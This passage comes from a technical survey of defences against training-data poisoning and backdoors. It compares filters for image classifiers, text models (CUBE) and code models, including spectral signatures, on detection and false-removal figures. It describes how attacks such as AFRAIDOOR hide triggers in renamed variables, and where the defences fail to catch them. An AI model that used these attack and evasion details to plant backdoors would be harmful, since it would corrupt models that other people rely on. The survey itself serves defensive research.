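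A frequency detector that used the Meta-Sift images as its reference set found 88.5% of the BadNets poison, compared with 89.3% using a truly clean set and 44.9% using a random one. Purity falls as the defender asks for more images. On the traffic signs, the selection stayed clean up to about 4,000 images when the attacker changed only labels, but under the Narcissus attack precision remained high only up to about 2,000.

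Meta-Sift's ranking is a poor filter if a defender uses it to remove the lowest-ranked images. Han and colleagues removed the 1,000 lowest-ranked images from CIFAR-10 and caught between 24 and 105 of 500 poisons, where random deletion would catch about ten. The images Meta-Sift selects as clean may also be unusually easy ones, since the weights depend on the loss, so they could be a weak reference for a detector that has to recognise unusual clean images.

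### Confusion training

Qi and colleagues use clean images to disrupt the base model's normal learning. Their method, confusion training, trains on two kinds of batch at once. One comes from the suspect dataset. The other consists of clean reference images with random wrong labels, which change every time. The combined loss is

ℓ = [ℓ_suspect + (λ − 1)ℓ_confusion] / λ,

where λ is large enough for the confusing labels to dominate.

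Suspect data might include a clean image of a cat and an image of a car with the trigger, both labelled "cat". The confusion batches contain cats with every label except "cat", so the model learns not to label ordinary cats "cat". These batches contain no triggers, so they don't contradict the link between the trigger and "cat" in the suspect data. After training, the model predicts "cat" for the triggered car but not for the clean cat. The defender flags the examples whose labels the model still predicts.

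The full method repeats the training several times. After each round it sets aside the examples with the highest loss, which are probably clean, and continues with the rest. This concentrates the poison, whereas an ordinary filter makes it rarer. If 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned and each round keeps half the images without losing any poison, the poisoned share rises from 1% to 8% in three rounds. The method then uses a clustering test similar to SCAn's to identify the suspicious classes. The reference images don't need human labels, because a model trained normally on the suspect data can label them.

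With 2,000 clean images, confusion training found at least 94% of the poisoned images in every attack on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, and after retraining the attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time. Using fewer clean images mainly increased false alarms, as these CIFAR-10 results show.

| Attack | Clean images | Poison removed | Clean images removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
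| BadNets patch | 2,000 | 100% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| BadNets patch | 250 | 100% | 14.4% | 1.0% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 2,000 | 96.0% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 250 | 84.3% | 17.2% | 0.6% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 2,000 | 96.2% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 250 | 92.7% | 21.4% | 2.1% |

The method was stable with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, which Qi and colleagues consider harder to train.

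Confusion training did worse in later tests by Yang and colleagues, even though they gave it 300 clean CIFAR-10 images, more than in the smaller setting above. It found an average of 80.3% of the poison across 12 attacks, but none of the Adaptive-Blend poison in any of ten runs. In those runs it still removed 5.6% of the clean images, so it may have filtered the wrong class. The attack also differed from the earlier version, using 500 mislabelled images instead of roughly 150.

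Han and colleagues tested confusion training on attacks without a trigger. The Bullseye Polytope attack still succeeded in 25% to 70% of trials after filtering, depending on how much the attacker could change each pixel. Confusion training disrupts the ordinary image features that these poisons rely on, so the model may fit neither the poisons nor the clean images. Among clean-label backdoors, it reduced the success rate of Narcissus to 9.9% but left Wicked-BadNets at 80.7%.

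### Raising the loss on suspect data

ASSET, which Pan and colleagues published in 2023, also uses clean images to shape training, but it makes the poison hard to fit. It trains the model to lower its loss on a clean reference set while raising its loss on the suspect data. These two goals largely cancel for clean images, which appear in both sets. Poisoned images appear only in the suspect data, so their loss goes up.

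A short calculation shows why. Let q be the poisoned share of the suspect data, and suppose that the clean images in both sets have the same average loss. The loss on the reference set minus the loss on the suspect set is then

L_clean − [(1 − q)L_clean + qL_poison] = q(L_clean − L_poison).

Training reduces this quantity by raising the loss on the poison relative to the loss on the clean images. Because of the factor q, rare poison has little influence on this basic objective. ASSET also did much worse against Sleeper Agent than against Narcissus in the tests by Lin and colleagues, which shows that changing how the model trains does not by itself make every kind of poison detectable.

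### SCR: rebuilding each image from clean ones

SCR trains its base model in the ordinary way and uses the clean images only afterwards, to compute the weighted averages described earlier.

For an image with representation h, SCR chooses weights αⱼ for the clean references hⱼ that minimise

‖h − Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ‖α‖²,

where the weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The second term, whose strength λ sets, discourages SCR from putting all the weight on one reference. The residual is h minus the weighted average.

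Suppose there are two clean references, at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the second term is ignored. A clean image at (3, 0.2) gets weights of one quarter and three quarters, which reconstruct it as (3, 0) and leave a residual of (0, 0.2). A poisoned image at (1, 2) is reconstructed as (1, 0), leaving a residual of (0, 2). Neither residual contains the ordinary horizontal variation. If SCR instead subtracted the class mean of (2, 0) from both images, the clean image would have a residual of (1, 0.2), which is mostly harmless variation.

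A large residual may just mean that the references include nothing similar, so SCR looks for a shift that many images share:

1. For each class, it fits the residuals with two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, one centred at zero and the other at an unknown shift u.
2. It compares the length of u across classes and selects any class that lies more than ten median absolute deviations above the median.
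3. In a selected class, it scores each image by how far its residual extends in the direction of u.
4. It rebuilds each clean reference from the other references and uses their scores to set a threshold that should wrongly flag about 1% of clean images.

Yang and colleagues compared several ways of rebuilding an image. Rebuilding it from only the closest reference detected 18.1% of the poison on CIFAR-10 and none on the other two datasets, probably because features specific to that reference remain in the residual. Scoring images by the length of the residual instead of its direction lowered the average detection rate on CIFAR-100 from 99.9% to 16.0%.

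The table gives averages after the defender removes the flagged images and retrains. The random filter removes the same number of images from each class.

| Dataset | Poison removed by SCR | Attack success after SCR | Attack success after random removal | Clean accuracy after SCR | Clean accuracy after removing exactly the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 0.5% | 93.6% | 94.6% | 94.9% |
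| CIFAR-100 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 66.5% | 74.8% | 74.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.8% | 0.1% | 59.6% | 63.1% | 63.0% |

SCR flagged no class in any of the three unpoisoned datasets. Its detection rate averaged above 98.9% with each of four network architectures, so it seems less sensitive to the choice of architecture than confusion training is.

However, SCR exceeded its 1% target for false alarms. On CIFAR-10, it removed about 2% of all clean images, or nearly 1,000. If they all came from the target class, SCR discarded about a fifth of that class's clean images. SCR probably missed its target partly because it chooses the direction u to fit the suspect images, which gives them higher scores than the references. Accuracy on the target class was 93.0% after retraining, compared with 95.3% after removing exactly the poisoned images.

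SCR also needs a fair amount of clean data. Thirty images per class means 300 for CIFAR-10, 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. Each of the last two equals 6% of the size of the training set. Detection gets worse with very few references. The references must also all be clean, because a poisoned one could help rebuild other poisoned images and remove the shift that SCR uses to detect poison. If 10% of the target class is poisoned, 30 images drawn from it at random have a 4% chance of all being clean.

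SCR found at least 98.6% of the poison on each dataset from Adaptive-Blend, an attack that targets latent separation in general. Yang and colleagues also tested an attack designed for SCR, but they put it in an appendix and draw no conclusion from it in the main text. Two features of SCR look like possible targets. SCR models only one shifted cloud per class, so an attacker could try triggers that shift representations in several directions. It also compares classes with one another, so an attack on most of them could raise the median. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several target classes to future work.

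### SAGE: features the attacker never touched

If the defender uses a network trained on other data, the attacker has no influence over its features. This also saves time, because the defender can reuse the network on many datasets. SAGE trains its network on CIFAR-100 in about 30 minutes and then checks 50,000 images in four minutes. But the network has never learned the trigger, so it responds no more strongly to it than to any other detail. It may also represent unfamiliar data badly, and Han and colleagues warn that SAGE could perform worse on medical images, for example.

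SAGE uses confirmed examples of poison to make up for the missing backdoor. It assesses every other image by a similarity-weighted vote among two verified poisons and 20 verified clean images. Ordinary classification training makes classes separable but doesn't guarantee that similar images lie close together, so Han and colleagues train their network on the same kind of vote. At each step, the network predicts the classes of 600 images from their similarity to 200 others, and training improves those predictions.

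If an image has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.7 to all 20 clean images, and the scale τ is 13, each poison's vote has about 13.5 times the weight of a clean image's. The score is 0.57, above the limit of 0.5, so SAGE removes the image. The poisons have to be about 0.18 more similar to the image than the clean images are to outweigh them. The paper also gives a learned τ of 3.5 for what appears to be the same setting, which would raise that difference to 0.65, so the margin in practice is unclear.

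The next table covers three triggerless attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 500 poisons and a limit of 16 on the pixel change.

| Attack | Poisons removed by SAGE | All images removed by SAGE | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, SAGE | Attack success, EPIC | Attack success, confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 497 | 769 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 496 | 832 | 100% | 0% | 15% | 70% |
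| Gradient matching | 480 | 897 | 95% | 5% | 5% | 15% |

EPIC defended against gradient matching as well as SAGE did, but removed more than 20,000 images. Accuracy in that test was 89.9% after SAGE and 94.9% without a defence. As with deep k-NN, a difference in training may explain some of the lost accuracy and some of the drop in attack success.

SAGE did less well elsewhere. On Tiny ImageNet it removed only about half of 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons, which still lowered attack success from 30% to 10%. Two clean-label backdoors with ordinary triggers, Wicked-Blended and Wicked-SIG, still succeeded 46.2% and 34.0% of the time after filtering. The lack of a learned backdoor could explain these results, but most of the filters that train on the poisoned data did worse. SPECTRE, for example, left the same attacks at 56.1% and 76.1%. FLARE lowered them to 10.2% and 7.2%, but the retrained models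 were wrong more than half the time.

The figure of 22 verified images also understates the work. When 1% of the data is poisoned, a reviewer who recognises every poison has to inspect about 200 random images to find two. If the reviewer caught clean-label poisons only as often as the annotators did, finding two would take more than 1,400 images. A defender who is already investigating a successful attack could find poisons faster, for example by tracing the suspicious prediction to its most influential training examples.

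Mistakes in verification could also change which images SAGE removes. If one of the 20 supposedly clean images in the example above were really a poison with a similarity of 0.9, the score would fall from 0.57 to 0.45 and SAGE would keep the image. Han and colleagues did not test this kind of error or any attack designed to evade SAGE. They point out that an attacker can't know which images the defender will verify, but an attacker could still make the poisons less similar to one another, so that two confirmed examples would be little help in finding the rest. This might make the poisons less effective.

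## What filters remove by mistake

Most filters look for examples that are unusual for their label, and clean data contains many of these, so the clean images a filter discards are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose 3% of the images labelled "cat" show hairless cats. These images share features that other cat images lack, so they can form a small cluster, which a size test treats as suspicious. They lie far from the class mean, which raises their spectral scores. The network also has few of them to learn from, so their loss may stay high for as long as a mislabelled image's would. Even a feature that acts like a trigger does not prove poisoning, since Tao and colleagues found natural backdoors in every normally trained model they examined.

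### Hairless cats and triggered cars

Suppose a class of 5,000 images contains 4,800 ordinary cats, 150 hairless cats (3%) and 50 cars with a trigger (1%). In a layer with two neurons, the ordinary cats form a cloud centred on zero with a variance of 1 in every direction. The hairless cats form an equally tight cloud six units above the ordinary cats, and the cars form one six units to the right of the ordinary cats.

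The hairless cats add 0.03 × 0.97 × 36, or 1.05, to the vertical variance. The cars add 0.01 × 0.99 × 36, or 0.36, to the horizontal variance. The principal direction is therefore almost vertical, and the spectral filter gives the hairless cats the highest scores. A defender who correctly assumes 50 poisoned images removes 75, all of them hairless cats. A defender who assumes twice as many removes nearly all the hairless cats and still leaves the cars.

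K-means has the same problem. Its best split separates the hairless cats from the rest of the class, although a split through the ordinary cats scores almost as well. The hairless cats make up only 3% of the class, so the filter marks them as poison under its 35% size limit. Exclusionary reclassification could keep them if a model trained without them still classifies most of them as cats. If that model classifies them as dogs, the test removes them, and in both cases the cars stay in the training set.

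Robust whitening helps only if the covariance estimate includes the hairless cats. The whitening would then shrink the vertical variation and make the cars stand out. But an estimator set to discard about 1% of the class would probably discard hairless cats first, because they inflate the variance more than the cars do. The table gives expected numbers, and its last row assumes that the defender knows the true covariance of the clean images.

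| Rule | Hairless cats removed (of 150) | Triggered cars removed (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral score, 75 removals | 75 | 0 |
| K-means with the 35% limit | 150 | 0 |
| Distance from the centre of the ordinary cats, 75 removals | 56 | 19 |
| Spectral score after whitening with the true clean covariance, 75 removals | 1 | 50 |

As with the blurry cat in the earlier example, a high-loss filter would probably remove the hairless cats before the cars, and a low-loss filter would do the reverse.

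### What a clean dataset loses

Even if the class contained no cars, the first two rules would remove the same hairless cats. Qi and colleagues measured this kind of loss by running four filters on an unpoisoned copy of CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy without a filter was 92.0%.

| Filter | Clean images discarded | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 15.0% | 90.9% |
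| SPECTRE | 1.5% | 91.6% |
| Activation clustering | 0.0% | 92.0% |
| SCAn | 0.0% | 92.0% |

The two filters that discarded data remove a fixed number of images, so they delete clean ones whenever there are fewer poisoned images than that number. Qi and colleagues do not say how many poisoned images they assumed for this test, but both results are consistent with 500. The spectral filter would then remove 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 15% of the dataset. SPECTRE would remove 750 images from one class, or 15% of that class and 1.5% of the dataset.

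Activation clustering and SCAn first test whether a class looks infected, so they can leave a clean dataset intact, but Tamang reported false alarms on unpoisoned data. In Qi and colleagues' experiments on poisoned data, activation clustering removed 7.1% of the clean images, or about 3,500, along with the BadNets poison. A single cluster under the 35% limit contains at most about 1,750 images, so the filter must also have deleted images from classes without poison. With 300 blended poisons, it removed 16.1% of the clean images.

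A filter may remove no clean images only because it rarely flags anything. In the smaller blended attack, activation clustering removed no images, clean or poisoned.

### When one class is 200 times larger than another

Fixed quotas do the most damage when classes differ in size. Lin and colleagues, who developed the noise-based detector RPP, made versions of several datasets with unequal class sizes. In one design, they kept one class of CIFAR-10 at full size and shrank the other nine equally. At a ratio of 200 to 1, the large class has 5,000 images and each small class has 25.

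Suppose an attacker adds 16 poisoned images to this dataset, about 0.3% of the total. A filter that removes 1.5 times that number from every class deletes 24 of the 25 images in each of nine of the ten classes, yet the overall false-removal rate is below 5%.

Unequal class sizes also make the attack easier. Lin and colleagues relabelled images from the small classes as the large one, which the network already tends to favour. On handwritten digits with 0.3% of the data poisoned, a trigger of the same strength succeeded 39.2% of the time when the classes were equal in size and 100% of the time at a ratio of 100 to 1.

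The table shows how six detectors performed against a BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10. SCALE-UP, a rival method, checks whether a prediction stays the same when the pixel values are scaled up.

| Detector | Poison removed, equal classes | Clean removed, equal classes | Poison removed, 100 to 1 | Clean removed, 100 to 1 | Poison removed, 200 to 1 | Clean removed, 200 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
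| Spectral signatures | 93.1% | 5.6% | 29.7% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Activation clustering | 97.8% | 2.8% | 39.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Confusion training | 93.9% | 8.7% | 0.0% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| TED | 100% | 2.9% | 76.9% | 9.3% | 46.7% | 12.6% |
| SCALE-UP | 100% | 19.3% | 90.7% | 45.3% | 67.3% | 54.1% |
| RPP | 98.5% | 5.9% | 100% | 9.2% | 83.3% | 14.3% |

At a class imbalance of 100 to 1, confusion training removed one in seven clean images and none of the poison. Lin and colleagues explain that the network predicts the large class for most inputs, so clean images with that label have a low loss even during confusion training. SCALE-UP has a similar problem, because predictions for clean images stay the same when the network strongly favours one class.

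The decline of spectral signatures and activation clustering on imbalanced data has been blamed on unreliable class statistics, but a lower poison fraction may explain part of it. If 0.3% of a balanced CIFAR-10 is poisoned, the 150 poisoned images make up about 3% of the target class. If one class is 200 times the size of each of the others, 0.3% of the dataset is 16 images, or about 0.3% of the large class. Both filters would struggle with so little poison even if all the classes were the same size.

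RPP's lead is smaller against other attacks. At 200 to 1, it found 41.5% of the Adaptive-Blend poison and discarded 10.2% of the clean images. Lin and colleagues also tested it on ten classes of wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, whose classes naturally differ in size. Against six attacks, RPP found 74.8% to 87.1% of the poison and removed 10.9% to 24.3% of the clean images.

### RPP's score and its guarantees

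In symbols, RPP's noise score is

ΔP(x) = E‖p(x) − p(x + noise)‖∞,

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network assigns to x, and ‖·‖∞ picks out the largest change in any of them. In practice, RPP averages over three noisy copies. If the probability of "cat" for a triggered car falls from 0.99 to 0.97, 0.98 and 0.96, its score is 0.02. A clean cat whose probability falls from 0.90 to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.70 has a score of 0.40.

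The defender computes the same score for 100 verified clean images. At the usual setting, the threshold is the sixth lowest of these scores, and RPP flags every training image at or below it. A new clean image from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 101 scores, so the chance of a false alarm is 6/101, or about 6%. The threshold varies with the network. On photographs of house numbers, it was around 0.5 when the classes were equal in size and 0.001 when the class imbalance was 200 to 1, where many clean predictions barely changed.

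Lin and colleagues also offer a certificate for detection. It states that RPP will detect a poisoned image if

‖δ‖ ≥ σ[Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)].

Here δ is the change the trigger makes to the pixels, ‖δ‖ its length, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The network gives the triggered image a probability p of belonging to the target class. ζ is an upper bound on the image's score, which RPP estimates with its threshold, and q is an upper bound on the probability that the network assigns the image to the target class when it has noise but no trigger. With σ = 1, p = 0.99, ζ = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the trigger would need a length of about 2.3. The certificate also assumes that noise always lowers the target-class probability of a triggered image.

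The published proof derives a lower limit on the score. It seems to show that an image scoring no more than ζ must have a trigger of at least a certain length, which is the converse of showing that every image with a trigger that long will be detected. An image with a long trigger could still score above ζ and escape detection, so the experiments are better evidence for RPP than the certificate is.

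The bound on false alarms has a sounder basis, but the main results often exceed it. With equal classes on CIFAR-10, RPP removed more than 6% of the clean images under seven of the ten attacks, and with unequal classes it removed up to 24.9%. This may be because the network trained on the inspected images but not on the verified ones. Training tends to make predictions more stable, which lowers the inspected images' scores. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues took both the inspected and the verified images from a set they had put aside, and the false alarm rate stayed between 4.0% and 5.5% with 100 verified images.

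Even a bound that holds may not protect small classes. At a class imbalance of 200 to 1, the nine small classes make up 4.3% of the clean data, so a detector could flag every image in them and stay within the 6% limit. Lin and colleagues warn that unrepresentative verified images could make false alarms uneven, especially for underrepresented groups, but they report one rate per dataset rather than one per class. RPP may make its mistakes on other images, since it flags images with stable predictions and these are often easy, typical ones.

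### Why overall accuracy can hide the harm

Researchers usually check for damage by measuring the retrained network's accuracy on all test images. This accuracy can stay almost the same even when a filter deletes a lot of clean data. After activation clustering removed 7.1% of the clean images in the BadNets test, accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 91.5% without a defence.

In the earlier example, hairless cats would make up 30 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images if they were as common there as in training. If the network's accuracy on them fell from 90% to 30%, overall accuracy would drop by 0.18 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for variation between training runs. SPECTRE's loss of 0.4 points on clean data corresponds to 40 test images. If all 40 belonged to the class that SPECTRE filtered, accuracy on that class fell by four points.

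Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a theoretical reason to expect rare examples to matter. He models each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, a few common and most rare. Some rare subpopulations have only one example in the training set, so the network has no similar examples from which to infer its label. It can classify later images from the same subpopulation correctly only by memorising the label of that single example.

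A learner cannot tell whether an isolated example represents a rare kind that will appear again or is a meaningless outlier. Feldman shows that when rare kinds together make up a substantial share of the data, a learner has to memorise these examples to get close to the best possible accuracy. A filter that deletes isolated examples removes the only evidence about some of these kinds. If 500 kinds each account for one image in 50,000, they make up 1% of the data. Losing all of them would lower overall accuracy by at most one percentage point, but the network might fail on every image of those kinds.

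### Limiting the damage

The defender can remove a fixed percentage of each class instead of a fixed number of images. Removing 5% would take one image from a class of 25 and 250 from a class of 5,000. This protects small classes but makes poison in them harder to remove. If an attacker adds 16 poisoned images to a class of 25, the 5% rule removes at most two images.

A separate threshold for each class, set from verified images of that class, would control false alarms more evenly. With RPP's ranking method, the lowest false-alarm rate is one in n + 1, where n is the number of verified images. Reaching 5% takes 19 images per class, which is most of the images in a class of 25. Lin and colleagues tested a weaker remedy, keeping a single threshold but drawing the verified images in the same proportions as the training set. Under the BadNets attack at 100 to 1, this reduced false removals from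 9.2% to 3.8%, but it also reduced detection from 100% to 86.1%.

Human review works well for natural subgroups because a person can judge a whole cluster at once. A reviewer would accept the label "cat" on a mosaic of 150 hairless cats but reject it on a mosaic of cars. Review helps less with clean-label poison, which annotators usually miss.

Relabelling can return some of the discarded images to the training set. In the continual-learning defence described earlier, Lin and colleagues first train the model on the images that pass the filter. The model then predicts a new label for each suspicious image. The defence compares two gradients with respect to the last-layer weights for that label, one from the image and one from the average representation of the class. If they point in nearly the same direction, the defence returns the image with its new label. The defence also never splits classes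 with fewer than ten images.

For cross-entropy loss, this gradient is (p − 1)h, where p is the probability of the proposed label and h is the input to the last layer. The factor p − 1 is negative for both gradients, so it affects their lengths but not the angle between them. The test therefore checks whether the image's representation points in the same direction as the class average. A typical image that the filter removed by mistake will probably pass, but an image of a hairless cat may fail for the same reason the filter flagged it.

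Down-weighting keeps the suspicious images in the training set but reduces their influence. With a weight of 0.1, 150 hairless cats would initially count as much as 15 ordinary images, and 50 poisoned cars as much as five. This could preserve some accuracy on hairless cats while weakening the backdoor. However, a large network that trains until it fits every example may eventually learn the trigger anyway, because a low weight slows learning but leaves the label unchanged.

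## Text classifiers, code models and instruction-tuning data

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. The same filters can run on text because a language model also turns each input into a vector of activations. Chen and colleagues tried activation clustering on film reviews in 2018. Text gives attackers a wider choice of triggers, though. Besides a rare word or a fixed sentence, they can use a grammatical pattern or a writing style, which leaves the defender no particular word to search for.

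### CUBE

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, trained BERT, a widely used language model, on film-review sentences poisoned with a word trigger. When they plotted its last-layer activations, the poisoned sentences formed a cluster of their own. They built a filter called CUBE on this observation:

1. It trains a model on the whole suspect dataset and records the representation of every text. Cui and colleagues used RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, for this step because they expected it to cope better with syntax and style triggers.
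2. It reduces the representations to ten dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. It then groups them with HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that can find clusters of different densities.
3. For each label, it keeps the largest cluster and deletes all the other examples.

CUBE has no separate test for whether a small cluster is poison, so it also deletes any natural subgroup that forms its own cluster.

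Cui and colleagues tested CUBE on film reviews (SST-2), short posts labelled as toxic or harmless (HSOL) and news articles sorted by topic (AG's News). They poisoned 10% of each dataset, choosing texts at random from all classes, so some already had the target label. In SST-2, which has 6,920 training sentences in two classes, poisoned examples therefore make up roughly 18% of the target class.

The word trigger was a meaningless string such as "cf", and the sentence trigger was "I watch this 3D movie". For the syntax trigger, the attacker rewrote each text with the same sentence structure, which opens with a subordinate clause. For the style trigger, the attacker rewrote each text in biblical style. The table gives attack success rates.

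| Dataset | Trigger | No filter | CUBE | Exactly the poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Word | 100% | 15.9% | 12.3% |
| SST-2 | Sentence | 100% | 24.0% | 15.4% |
| SST-2 | Syntax | 86.1% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| SST-2 | Style | 77.3% | 22.4% | 29.0% |
| HSOL | Word | 99.8% | 100% | 7.8% |
| HSOL | Sentence | 100% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| HSOL | Syntax | 98.2% | 10.5% | 7.7% |
| HSOL | Style | 70.4% | 5.9% | 3.8% |
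| AG's News | Word | 100% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| AG's News | Sentence | 100% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| AG's News | Syntax | 98.1% | 5.7% | 5.0% |
| AG's News | Style | 82.2% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

The last column shows how often a model without the backdoor makes the same error. This rate is high on SST-2 because rewriting a sentence can change its meaning. For example, a negative review rewritten in biblical language may no longer read as negative. The 45.6% for the syntax trigger is therefore only about 13 percentage points worse than a perfect filter would achieve.

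CUBE came close to the perfect filter in most of the 12 tests but did nothing against the word trigger on HSOL, and Cui and colleagues do not explain why. The ONION defence, which deletes words that make a sentence less fluent, lowered that attack's success rate to 43.4%.

CUBE's main advantage is against triggers that are not words. BKI, which looks for words with an unusually strong influence on the model, matched CUBE against the word trigger on SST-2, with an attack success rate of 15.8%. Against the syntax trigger, BKI left the attack success rate at 88.5%.

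CUBE had little effect when less of the data was poisoned. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024), which proposes an attack called EST-Bad, reports tests on SST-2 with 0.3% of the dataset poisoned, or about 21 sentences (0.6% of the target class). CUBE lowered EST-Bad's success rate from 93.5% to 91.1%, and lowered the rates of the five older attacks in the comparison by three to six points. The small amount of poison therefore probably explains CUBE's weak results more than EST-Bad's design does.

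### Spectral scores for source code

Researchers have also tested these filters on models that read source code. A common task is code summarisation, in which the model writes a short description of a function. An attacker might want the model to describe dangerous code as safe. The trigger must not change what the program does, so attackers insert dead code (lines that never affect the result) or rename variables.

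According to *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted spectral signatures to code in 2022 with two changes. They took the representation from the output of the model's encoder and attention layer, and they scored each example along the top ten or more singular vectors instead of only the first.

Using more directions can help, as in the earlier example with the stretched cloud. The top direction alone did not separate the poison from the clean points because it followed the clean points' spread. Summing the squared projections on both directions gives the poisoned points an average score of about 34 and the clean points about 5. But each further direction also adds ordinary variation to every score, so using too many makes the poison harder to detect again.

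### Variable names as triggers

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, designed an attack, AFRAIDOOR, that gives each function its own trigger. The attacker first trains a small substitute model on clean code and then chooses new variable names as follows:

1. The attacker replaces the variable names in a function with placeholders and computes how the substitute model's loss for the target output changes with the token at each placeholder.
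2. For each variable, the attacker averages these gradients over all the places where the variable occurs.
3. The attacker picks the name that should lower the loss most, according to the average, and uses it throughout the function.

Renaming the variables leaves the program's behaviour unchanged but makes a model more likely to produce the target output. Yang and colleagues expected such examples to be hard to find because the edits are small, move each example towards the target, and differ from function to function. The attacker does not need to know which model the victim will train.

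"Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models" compares AFRAIDOOR with two older triggers, one that inserts the same dead code into every poisoned example and one that generates varied dead code from a grammar. The table gives the share of poisoned examples that each detection method found.

| Method and task | Fixed dead code | Varied dead code | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, summaries | 94.7% | 95.0% | 1.4% |
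| Spectral signatures, method names | 89.5% | 74.5% | 29.8% |
| ONION, summaries, 5% poisoned | 91.3% | 89.0% | 2.6% |
| Three human reviewers | 100% | 88.9% | 4.5% |

Activation clustering did not separate poisoned examples well for any of the triggers. After filtering and retraining, the success rates of the dead-code attacks dropped sharply, but AFRAIDOOR's remained high.

The 1.4% detection rate is worse than chance. When 5% of the examples are poisoned, the filter usually removes 7.5% of the dataset, and removing that many examples at random would catch about 7.5% of the poison. The renamed examples must often have scored lower than ordinary code, as the hidden-trigger images of Saha and colleagues did.

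### Which settings make the method work

In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues asked whether such failures come from the settings rather than the method. They tested all 28 combinations of seven numbers of singular vectors (k) between 1 and 50, two models to supply the representations (CodeBERT and CodeT5), and removal of either 10% or 15% of the data. They ran each combination on a Python function summarisation task, against the same three kinds of trigger at three poison rates. Without a filter, every attack succeeded 100% of the time.

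With 1% of the dataset poisoned, the success rates of all three attacks fell to 0% under both the usual settings (k = 10 and removal of 1.5 times the poisoned share) and the best ones.

| Trigger | Share of dataset poisoned | Attack success, usual settings | Attack success, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed dead code | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Varied dead code | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
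| Varied dead code | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Renamed variables | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Renamed variables | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

The researchers chose the best settings based on the measured results, so the last column is an upper bound on what tuning can achieve. A defender who does not know the trigger could not choose settings this way.

The order of difficulty is the reverse of what Yang and colleagues found. Here the renamed variables were the easiest attack to stop. Part of the reason is that this attack needs more poison. If a share q of the dataset is poisoned, and a filter catches a share R of the poison while removing a share r of all examples, the poisoned share of the remaining data is

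q(1 − R)/(1 − r).

With 5% of the data poisoned and 15% removed, examples poisoned by renaming made up 0.33% of the remaining data under the best settings, and the attack failed completely. Examples poisoned with fixed dead code made up only 0.17% of the remaining data, but that attack still succeeded 28.1% of the time.

The results on detection still conflict. By the same formula, a remaining share of 0.33% means that the filter caught about 94% of the renamed examples, while Yang and colleagues report a detection rate of 1.4% for the same task. Removing three times as many examples as were poisoned would help, but it could not explain such a large difference if the poison had scored as low as in the earlier tests. Le and colleagues do not reconcile the two results.

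Their study's clearest advice is to use more singular vectors when poison is rare. With 1% of the dataset poisoned, the average attack success rate was 10.8% with ten or more singular vectors and 97.8% with three or fewer. This fits the stretched-cloud example, since rare poison adds little variance and its direction ranks lower. They also recommend small k for higher poison rates, but the evidence for this is weak. At 5%, the average success rates were 75.9% for small k and 82.2% for large k, each with a margin of more than ten points.

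To choose between the two, a defender needs some idea of the poison rate. Le and colleagues suggest comparing the model's test score with published results. With fixed dead code in 10% of the data, the score on a test set poisoned at the same rate rose from 17.7 to 26.1 BLEU, which measures how closely generated text matches a reference. The score rose because the backdoored model gets all the triggered examples right, as they share the same target summary. The check works only if the defender's test data comes from the same poisoned source, and it is of little use at low poison rates.

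Le and colleagues also argue that researchers should judge filters by the clean share of the remaining data instead of the detection rate, because the clean share correlated better with attack success (0.76 against 0.31 overall). This makes sense when poison rates differ, since the same detection rate leaves more poison behind in a more heavily poisoned dataset. At a single poison rate, however, the formula implies that the two measures should rank the settings almost identically, and the published correlations at 5% are 0.57 and −0.05. The definitions of the measures do not explain that gap. A defender with a real dataset also cannot compute either measure.

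A smaller test used Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model with 1.5 billion parameters, and poisoned 1% of the data. Raising k from 10 to 50 halved the attack's success rate for renamed variables, from 25% to 12.5%, and for varied dead code, from 100% to 50%. Fixed dead code still succeeded 100% of the time. The improvement may be due to chance. With varied dead code, the clean share of the remaining data was the same to four decimal places at both settings, and all the success rates are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that they come from very few triggered test inputs.

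### When the output is free text

Instruction tuning trains a language model to follow users' requests, using pairs of instructions and responses. The responses may be translations, stories or lists, so there is no label by which to group the examples. If a filter compares them all together, there is far more natural variation among them than among images of a single class, such as cats, and the difference between a poem and a tax question is likely to be larger than any difference a trigger adds.

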